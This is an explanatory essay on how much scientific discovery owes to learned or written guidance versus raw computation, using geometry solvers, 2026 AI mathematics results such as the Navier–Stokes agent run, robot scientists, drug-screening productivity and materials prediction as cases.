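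The fairest test of the rules is to compare them with random points, since both use the same engine. Duan and colleagues ran this comparison on a larger set of 409 problems. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the rules solved 263 and random points solved 204. Giving the random method four times as many attempts raised its total only to 218. The rules therefore helped more than a fourfold increase in speed. AlphaGeometry solved 177 on the same computer with an added graphics processor, but the time limit forced it to keep only 16 lines of search open instead of its usual 512.

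Trinh and colleagues varied the training and the search separately. AlphaGeometry's reported score fell from 25 to 21 when they used a fifth of the training data, and also when they cut the number of open lines of search from 512 to eight. Cutting the data fivefold lowered the score as much as cutting the search 64-fold, so doubling the data helped more than doubling the search in this range. This is a rough estimate because there were only 30 problems, but it shows that computation before use and computation during use can partly replace each other.

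Euclid-Omni was trained on 100,000 example problems, compared with 100 million for AlphaGeometry. But Euclid-Omni's language model, which had seven billion parameters, had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and a fair account of the system's training would include that. AlphaGeometry's language model had 151 million parameters and was trained from scratch.

Later developments favour Sutton's expectation that learning eventually overtakes hand-written rules. AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those that do not fit the original test's format, compared with 54% for the first version. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that general language models reached gold-medal level on the whole 2025 olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. HAGeo's rules are useless for the algebra and number theory problems in that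 contest, but for plane geometry alone they remain a strong alternative that needs little computing power.

### Grasp and grind

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, avoids choosing between knowledge and computation by measuring the work a system needs. Sunehag calls the performance a system can reach on a task at each work budget its grasp of that task. The information the system receives from outside has a fixed limit, because a hint can replace some of the work. Grind is success that a system achieves through a lot of work despite low grasp.

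Suppose one model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and another solves it in 40%. To have at least a 90% chance of solving it, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs five. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the second model encodes better knowledge of the problem, although the first can reach the same answer with more attempts.

Sunehag's term for what training adds is work-reducing information: anything a system has stored that lowers the least work needed for a task. To measure it, we compare two versions of the system that differ only in the stored part:

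work saved = least work without the stored part − least work with it

For example, we could test a chess engine with and without its book of opening moves. The definition covers the stored part whether a person wrote it or a computer produced it, so DENDRAL's rules and AlphaGeometry's parameters both qualify.

A very short piece of information can save a lot of computation. For example, suppose each cell in a long row contains 0 or 1, and at every step it becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it does not. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates if we simulate every step. But most of the influences cancel out, so a single comparison gives the same answer. The value is 0 if that cell and the one 1,024 places to its right started with the same value, and 1 if they did not.

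Someone still has to find the rule. Sunehag treats this as a separate task and defines its "acquisition depth" as the least work it requires, again with a strict limit on outside information. Training a model is work of this kind, so the useful question is whether the model later saves more work than it took to acquire.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs 1,000,000 units of work, and a problem costs 1,000 units without the trained model and 10 with it. For N problems, training is worthwhile if

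1,000,000 + 10N < 1,000N

which means that N must be greater than 1,000,000 ÷ 990, or about 1,010.

| Problems | Work without training | Work with training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,010 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1,010 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 |
| 1,011 | 1,011,000 | 1,010,110 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Sunehag's version of this calculation also includes the resources needed to keep the stored information. If storage and maintenance add 490 units per problem, the saving falls from 990 to 500 and the break-even point rises to 2,000 problems. If they add 990 or more, training never breaks even.

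Training a model never saves resources on a one-off problem that takes fewer resources to solve directly than the training would. A single very hard problem can justify training, as in systems that keep training a model on the one problem they are used to solve. Rare use can also make stored information not worth keeping. In one of Sunehag's examples, the information is useful only at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million stages it has been useful just 20 times, so even a little upkeep at every stage eventually takes more resources than the information saves.

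Problems unlike the training data cause a similar loss. Suppose the model helps with only some problems, and on the others the system uses 10 units running the model before falling back on the 1,000-unit method. If the model helps with one problem in ten, the average saving is 90 units, and the savings make up for the training after about 11,100 problems. If it helps with one in a hundred, the average saving is zero.

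AlphaGeometry's training was valuable because it led to solutions that the older hand-written rules had not found with a similar amount of search. Processor time alone doesn't capture this benefit, and by that measure the training looks inefficient. Generating the training data took 7.2 million processor hours. The older rules used 250 processors for an hour and a half, or 375 processor hours, on each problem, so the same processor time would have covered searches on 19,200 problems. The IMO has set only about 400 problems in its history, across all subjects.

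AlphaFold is at the other extreme, because one trained network can predict the structures of any number of proteins, while determining a structure in the laboratory often takes months. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of human proteins had any experimental structure in the public archive when Google DeepMind applied AlphaFold to all of them.

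### Written, learned and searched

When a discovery involves a trained model, asking whether it came from knowledge or computation is too vague. It is more informative to separate the guidance people wrote, the guidance the system learned from data, and the search the system ran when used.

| System | Written by people | Learned from data | Search at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAGeo | rules for deduction and for choosing points | none | up to 4,096 attempts |
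| AlphaGeometry | rules for deduction | which points to add | up to 512 lines of search at once |
| AlphaFold | a network design based on geometry and physics | how sequences relate to shapes | repeated refinement of one prediction |

Written guidance takes experts' time, which faster chips do not reduce. Learned guidance needs data and a lot of computation in advance, but many users can then share the trained model. Search has to start again for each new problem, though it can work on problems unlike any in the training data.

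Learned guidance can come from generated data or from measurements. AlphaGeometry's training examples all followed from rules of geometry that the program already had, so more processors could produce more of them. AlphaFold's examples came from decades of laboratory measurements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) points out that processing data cannot add information about the outside world, although a better search procedure can make more of the existing information usable. Faster chips can therefore speed up learning a great deal in mathematics, where a program can generate and check its own examples. In biology, they help only until the system has extracted what the measurements contain, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace new experiments.

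## What the AI mathematics of 2026 shows

Extra computation should help more in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof checker such as Lean lets a search continue without waiting for a person or a laboratory. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some solutions took thousands of agents and others took one. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a program for running code.

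### How the Navier–Stokes run worked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

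OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof:

1. OpenAI began training a new model on August 28 and saw a jump in its mathematical ability. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. The official problem has four versions. Some groups of agents got the two that would prove that flows stay smooth, and others got the two that would disprove it. Agents could exchange messages within their group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code.
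3. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After about 50 hours they proved that a smooth flow can break down there, even with no outside force.
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
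6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, some 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. The terms in the equations grow without limit but must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth outside force.

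### A century of work in 88 hours

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. The table gives the per-agent figures, assuming all 10,000 agents ran from start to finish.

| | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Tokens per second | 41 | 410,000 |
| Messages | 270, or one every 20 minutes | 2.7 million |

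Some agents joined late, so those that were running must have been somewhat faster than 41 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed for a language model. A single agent at that speed would have needed about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens, so the run's scale came from parallel work rather than fast individual agents.

Parallel agents use tokens inefficiently. In an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time because the agents worked simultaneously. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

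If that estimate held for all four tenfold steps from one agent to 10,000, the whole group would match one agent working 81 to 625 times as long. That agent would use only 1 to 8 billion tokens, but it would take between ten months and six years. This extrapolates far beyond Ord's estimate and assumes that one agent could keep making progress for years. A study reported by The Decoder also found teams inefficient, with single agents completing about three times as many tasks per token as centrally coordinated teams.

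### What the run says about computation and guidance

The cost is the clearest evidence for the computation view. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes solution at $2.7 million, compared with an average of $110 for nine other problems that AI had solved. These two figures are very uncertain because AI companies publish little about their computation, but they differ by a factor of about 24,000.

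There is also good evidence that guidance mattered. OpenAI launched the effort only after its new model showed a jump in ability, and replaced that model with a better one partway through. People also chose the versions of the problem, included the easier Euler problem and decided when to move the agents. The Euler solution took about 5,000 hours of agent time, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Like a click in Simon's safe, it showed the researchers where to concentrate a much larger search.

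About 170 billion of the tokens went to other problems, including Euler, and OpenAI announced no other Millennium solution from the effort. So a large amount of computation with the same model was not enough by itself to solve another one. But this is weak evidence against the computation view, because the other five open Millennium problems got at most 34 billion tokens each on average and lost agents once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

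The run doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because they all changed at once. OpenAI has not reported giving 10,000 copies of an older model the same problem, or trying the new model with 100 agents and no exchange of ideas between groups.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned how independent the run was. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. Willison dates their breakthrough to August 15. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had heard about their research direction and raced ahead with it, and whether their private work in Codex had played a role.

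OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says the two proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour gave it some guidance. The rumour was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. But it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, which made an expensive attempt look worthwhile. Searching is easier with such a hint than with no idea whether an answer is within reach.

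### One agent and one prompt

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and almost all the papers came from a single agent with a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, a typical result took about as many tokens as one of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents.

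These budgets leave little room for brute force. If a proof takes 20,000 tokens, then 20 million tokens are enough for a thousand complete attempts, or about ten bits of trial and error. Even the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would be enough for only 6.5 million attempts, or about 23 bits. A proof with 100 steps and two plausible options at each step has 2^100 possible versions, or 100 bits. Most of the narrowing must come from the model's training and from signs of progress during the search.

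OpenAI did use mass trial in another sense, by giving the model about 4,000 problems, or about 11 attempts for every result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 including the failures. Some of the 372 results are partial. OpenAI lists 63% of those problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to produce answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems. In August, according to Slashdot, OpenAI had put the cost of Astra's new results on ten long-open problems at $2,000. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI could choose which successes to announce.

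One of the October proofs shows a model changing the formulation of a problem by itself. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. The question remained open for fractions because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among them. The model proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, using an argument that does not need the formula. In the work on the uncertainty inequality, people had to make this kind of change themselves.

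### Does AI win by mass trial?

The October results come from problems that OpenAI chose. Binder avoided this selection problem by ranking open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. AI, or people with a lot of help from AI, solved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four.

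| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

If AI succeeded mainly by trying candidates in bulk, we would expect it to find unusually many counterexamples. A program can disprove a claim about all whole numbers by testing one number after another until the claim fails, but it can't prove the claim this way because there are infinitely many numbers to test. Some mathematicians had speculated earlier in the year that language models were especially good at counterexamples.

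Binder found no sign of this. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both groups. Leech and colleagues similarly counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%.

This counts against the simplest form of the mass-trial idea, but it cannot rule out trial and error. A system may try thousands of proof strategies and publish only the one that works, and that proof will look the same as one found on the first attempt. The small budgets are stronger evidence because they limit how many strategies a system could have tried, but Binder had cost data for only nine of the ordinary solutions.

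### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they lie exactly on its centre line. In October, an OpenAI model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. According to its paper, the main contribution was making two existing methods compatible. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

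People were much more closely involved in this search than in the typical October result. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since university. The search began in a simpler setting, and Alpöge then steered it towards one that seemed to allow two ideas to be combined. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

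The proof therefore combined an expert's sense of direction with a model's learned prior. Nobody has published a comparison, such as an attempt by the same model alone, that would show how much effort Alpöge's direction saved. But the objection that AI companies choose which successes to announce applies less to this result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

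### Gains that faster machines cannot match

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that another Claude model, an internal one, found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI independently reached the same conclusion about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The Pythagorean triples problem can be translated into this form. Trying every combination of values takes 2^n tests, and the best earlier algorithms took roughly 2^(0.4n) steps in the worst case. With such an algorithm, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about 25 more variables.

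Many computer scientists believed that the exponent had to grow in proportion to n, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm refutes it, because its exponent grows more slowly than n. To see what this means, compare 2^(0.4n) with an invented algorithm that takes 2^(10√n) steps:

| Variables | 2^(0.4n) | 2^(10√n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^40 | 2^100 |
| 625 | 2^250 | 2^250 |
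| 2,500 | 2^1,000 | 2^500 |
| 10,000 | 2^4,000 | 2^1,000 |

With 10,000 variables, the invented algorithm saves as much time as doubling the machine's speed 3,000 times. The saving keeps growing as the problem gets larger, as it does with Karatsuba's method for multiplying numbers.

However, a better growth rate may have no practical value. In this example, the new algorithm is worse up to 625 variables, and at that size neither algorithm could finish on any conceivable computer. Aaronson (2026) makes a similar point in *The Mathocalypse* about one of the October results, an algorithm for Fourier transforms whose running time grows very slightly more slowly than the standard method's. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Real problems can also be much easier than the worst case. For example, Heule and colleagues settled the Pythagorean triples problem, with its 3,745 variables,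 in about 2^57 operations.

Improvements in growth rate can also reach a limit. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n^3 arithmetic operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and proved that no method can have a lower one.

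For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from n^3 to n^2.25 saves a factor of 1,000, or ten bits, if we ignore constant factors. An exponent of 2 would have saved another factor of ten, but we now know that no algorithm can achieve it. The proof limits how much any new idea can gain in this case, though better programs can still reduce the constant factors and faster or additional machines can shorten the wait.

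### Solutions without understanding

A few days before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving such problems is mainly a way to develop understanding. By Sunehag's summary, Tao argued that a solution would add almost nothing to mathematics if an autonomous AI system produced it with enormous computing resources and kept the process out of public view. In Sunehag's terms, such a solution would be a success through grind that leaves people's grasp unchanged.

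A good proof often contains a method that works on other problems and so can improve search heuristics. If neither people nor machines can extract the method, the next problem takes as much work as the last.

Others built on the Navier–Stokes proof almost immediately. In a paper posted the day after its release, researchers used a language model to inspect the Lean version and prove a further result. Sunehag notes that another paper explained part of the construction in simpler terms and modelled its centre more clearly. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the 3-SAT result. So a solution from a large, private search can still lead to reusable ideas, although people had to do more work to find them.

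Tao's complaint about hidden processes still applies to most of the October release. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of its results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. But AI systems may not need human understanding to reuse a result. Four other papers in the same release cite the proof about the zeros of the zeta function.

The Riemann proof is the hardest test of Tao's argument, because it arrived as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all the files by computer within a day and found no errors. A shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the announcement. Explaining the argument to people is taking longer. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but it does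 not fully prove 13 of the statements it relies on.

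## What changes when every test is a laboratory experiment

A computer checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in less than a day, about as long as a biologist waits to learn whether one strain of yeast grows on one mixture of nutrients. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests in biomedicine are often slow and costly, and that each gives only part of the answer.

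If choosing an experiment takes an hour of computing and running it takes 48 hours, an infinitely fast computer would shorten each round by only about 2%, whereas choosing experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds would halve the project's duration. Even spending much more computing time on each choice can shorten the project if it reduces the number of rounds enough.

Laboratories can also run experiments faster by adding robots. In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King, Young and colleagues (2005) planned a machine that could start 1,000 yeast experiments a day. They wanted to study strains that each lack one of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, using about 500 nutrients. They estimated that testing every pair of nutrients on every strain would take 1.5 billion experiments. Counting each pair only once halves that, but the robot would still need about 2,000 years. They concluded that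 the only way to understand such cells is "to be intelligent, and to do large numbers of experiments".

### Which experiment should come next?

The group had already built a simpler robot at Aberystwyth in Wales to work out what yeast genes do. Many genes carry the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that drives one step in the cell's chemistry. Yeast makes three of its amino acids through a chain of such steps. If a gene for one step is missing, the yeast cannot grow unless its food contains a substance from further along the chain. The substances that restore growth therefore show where the chain is broken.

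Each of the robot's hypotheses matched one gene to one step. A logical model of the chain predicted whether the yeast would grow in each possible experiment if a given hypothesis were true. After every result, the program discarded the hypotheses that had made the wrong prediction and chose another experiment. Finding the cheapest possible sequence of experiments is itself an intractable search, so the program used an estimate:

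expected cost = price of this test + average price of a later test × expected number of later tests

A yes-or-no test can at best halve a set of equally likely hypotheses, so the program used the bits of uncertainty that would remain after a test to estimate how many more tests it would need.

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and a typical test costs £10. A £10 test that splits them four and four leaves two bits of uncertainty, which will cost another £20 to resolve, so the expected total is £30. A test that separates one hypothesis from the other seven leaves about 2.5 bits on average, which will cost about £24.60 to resolve, so it is the better choice only if it costs less than about £5.40.

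Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes how the group tested this rule. They had eight yeast strains and nine substances they could add singly or in pairs, which gives 45 possible additions for each strain, or 360 experiments in total. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. In simulations, the program worked out most of the genes in five rounds.

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reported the results with the real robot. Choosing experiments by the robot's rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

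The hundredfold figure overstates the value of information because it counts only the price of chemicals, and the most expensive chemical cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. A fifth of the possible additions contained that chemical, so a program could save a lot of money just by avoiding it. The threefold saving is more informative because the cheapest-first method also avoided that chemical. But in the group's earlier simulations, cheapest-first cost less in chemicals than the guided method, though it took longer.

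When choosing experiments, the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists needed about as many rounds as the robot, according to the study as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Guidance can save more when there are more experiments to choose from. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same cost rule to a 1,515-gene model of the bacterium *E. coli*. The system recovered a deleted gene function with three experiments, while random choice needed 25 and cost ten times as much. On a harder problem, where two enzymes can do the same job, the system needed 20 experiments, and random choice had not succeeded after 64.

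Faster computation contributed to this result. The new system predicts the outcomes of experiments 170 times as fast as a standard logic program, which makes it practical to compare many possible experiments before choosing one. However, Ai and colleagues simulated the experiments with the same model from which they had deleted the gene function, so the right answer was always among the hypotheses.

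### Adam and its twelve genes

The robot scientist Adam came into service at the end of 2005, after the 2004 study. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it looked for the genes behind enzymes that yeast was known to have:

1. Adam picked an enzyme with no known yeast gene.
2. It looked up the genes for that enzyme in other organisms.
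3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis.
4. Its model of yeast chemistry predicted which nutrients would affect the growth of a strain without that gene.
5. Its robot arms grew the strain with and without those nutrients, alongside normal yeast for comparison.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. In 2009, the group reported that Adam's experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Six of the others already had support in published work that was missing from Adam's database. The group also tested three genes for one of the enzymes by hand, and the results agreed with Adam's.

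Thirteen enzymes and about 6,000 genes make 78,000 possible pairs. Adam tested only 20, narrowing the search by about 12 bits. Most of its hypotheses seem to have been right, whereas 20 random pairs would almost certainly all have been wrong. Adam's similarity search drew on decades of biologists' work on other organisms, so its success is good evidence for the knowledge view.

One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Adam identified a gene as coding for the enzyme glutaminase because the strain without the gene grew as the model predicted. But the gene also helps regulate the cell's chemistry, which could explain the same growth. Adam's model did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not generate the alternative hypothesis or choose an experiment to test it.

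### When random experiments win

Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman made a broader case against guidance in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (2022). They simulated groups of scientists who run experiments in an artificial world, form theories about it and learn from each other. Some chose experiments to confirm their theories, some to refute them, some to settle disagreements with other scientists, and some at random.

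The agents that chose at random ended up with the most accurate theories of the world as a whole. Those guided by theory collected less varied data, which were also easier to explain. Their theories fitted these data well, so they seemed to be succeeding even though their theories were wrong about most of the world.

This result is consistent with the yeast experiments. The Aberystwyth robot had a nearly complete model and a short list of hypotheses that included the right answer, so it only had to eliminate the others. The simulated scientists had to build their theories from nothing, and a poor early theory could keep them away from the data that would have corrected it. A theory is therefore most useful for guiding experiments when it is already roughly right.

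Random choice also relied on work people had done beforehand. Dubova and colleagues had defined the artificial world and what the agents could measure in it, so every random experiment was sensible. A real laboratory doesn't come with a predefined set of sensible experiments. A biologist who mixed random chemicals in random amounts would learn almost nothing, and the random method in the yeast study chose only from the 360 experiments that people had selected.

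AutoDiscovery, described in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), instead uses surprise to guide its search. It is designed to explore a dataset without a research question from a person. A language model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it on the data. The system queries the model several times on whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. If the model's answer is yes eight times out of ten beforehand and once out of ten afterwards, the system's estimate of the model's belief falls from 75% to about 45%. Because the estimate has crossed 50%, the result counts as a surprise. The system then devotes more of its tests to hypotheses related to those that produced surprises, while still trying some neglected ones.

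Agarwal and colleagues gave each method 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, from fields such as biology and economics. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods. Human experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of those they reviewed.

AutoDiscovery's advantage is not evidence against Dubova and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. AutoDiscovery found more surprising results, as it was designed to, but nobody tested whether those results led to a better theory. Its tests also used few resources because they analysed existing data. In a laboratory, following up surprises would be riskier because many unexpected results come from contamination or faulty equipment. The first Aberystwyth robot gave wrong readings about a quarter of the time.

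### Sixty years of faster drug screening

Drug companies have tested brute force on a much larger scale. In a typical screen, robots test every compound in a large collection against a target, such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues compared the growing power of such tools with the number of new drugs. By the end of the 1990s, chemists could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as in the early 1980s. DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the cost of screening had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

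Over the same decades, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the fall at roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. US regulators kept approving about 20 to 30 drugs a year until 2010, but companies spent far more on each one.

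The 2012 paper suggested four main causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies responded to competition by adding staff and money. They also overestimated how much basic research and brute-force screening would help.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, developed the last point with a mathematical model. Screening tests and animal experiments are useful only if their results predict what happens in patients. They measured this by correlation, where 0 means a test is no guide and 1 means it ranks candidates perfectly. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

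A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a company tests many compounds and keeps the one with the best score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, the chosen compound's expected quality is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between score and true quality. The table gives this expected quality in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
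|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

A test with a correlation of 0.6 does about as well on 1,000 compounds as one with a correlation of 0.4 does on a million. The top score rises very slowly as the number of compounds grows, and with a poor test, much of that rise comes from compounds that look good only by chance.

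Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test has become less predictive. Where animal tests worked well, as with bacterial infections, companies found good drugs, and these later became cheap. Research then moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which there are no reliable animal tests. This would explain why such large improvements in screening had so little effect. But it remains a hypothesis, because the correlation with results in patients is unknown for most tests, and nobody has shown that the average has fallen.

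Other explanations could account for some of the fall in productivity, leaving less to blame on brute force. The easiest biological targets may have run out, although Scannell thinks that plenty remain. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also learned quickly by experimenting on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable. And most of the cost comes from drugs that fail, often in expensive clinical trials, so cheaper screening can reduce only a small part of it. Productivity might have fallen even further without the new tools. Still, making one stage vastly faster was not enough to speed up the whole process.

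The figures have improved somewhat since 2010. Approvals per year have roughly doubled, partly because genetic methods help companies find drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, though these drugs have fewer potential patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that a new drug costs over $3.5 billion and finds that efficiency has stabilised but not lastingly recovered, mainly because many drugs still fail in late trials.

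Defenders of brute force can argue that even the largest screens were too small. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* states that going from hundreds of thousands of compounds to several million hardly improves the results, but predicts that libraries of billions, which computers can screen by simulation, will make a real difference. By the calculation above, going from a million compounds to a billion would raise the expected top score by only about a quarter, so for the larger library to make a real difference, the simulations would also have to predict results in patients reasonably well.

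### Choosing compounds instead of testing them all

Adam's successor, Eve, can replace part of a brute-force screen with guided choice. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) explains that Eve first tests a random sample of its compounds and learns which chemical structures go with a strong effect. It then selects the next 64 compounds, favouring those whose predicted effect is high or very uncertain. The random sample and the compounds with uncertain predictions offer some protection against the trap Dubova and colleagues described.

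According to the group's cost model, choosing compounds in this way is cheaper than testing them all. But Eve made its best-known discovery by brute force. It tested about 1,600 existing drugs and found that TNP-470, a compound developed to treat cancer, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. Since Eve can test over 10,000 compounds a day, choosing which drugs to test could have saved only a few hours.

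Guidance saves more when tests are slower or there are more options. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a system that adjusted the conditions of an enzyme test. It had to try only 7% of the possible combinations, a saving of almost four bits.

### Predicted crystals and real ones

Materials scientists can replace many experiments with calculation, at least at first. Google DeepMind's GNoME searches for crystals that should be stable, meaning they should not break down into other compounds (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate crystal, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones. The results then become training data for the next round.

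After six rounds, the share of checked structures that proved stable had risen from under 6% to over 80%. The network's guidance therefore cut the slow calculations needed per stable crystal by a factor of at least 13, or 3.7 bits. The project found 2.2 million structures more stable than those known before, and about 380,000 of these remained stable when compared with each other.

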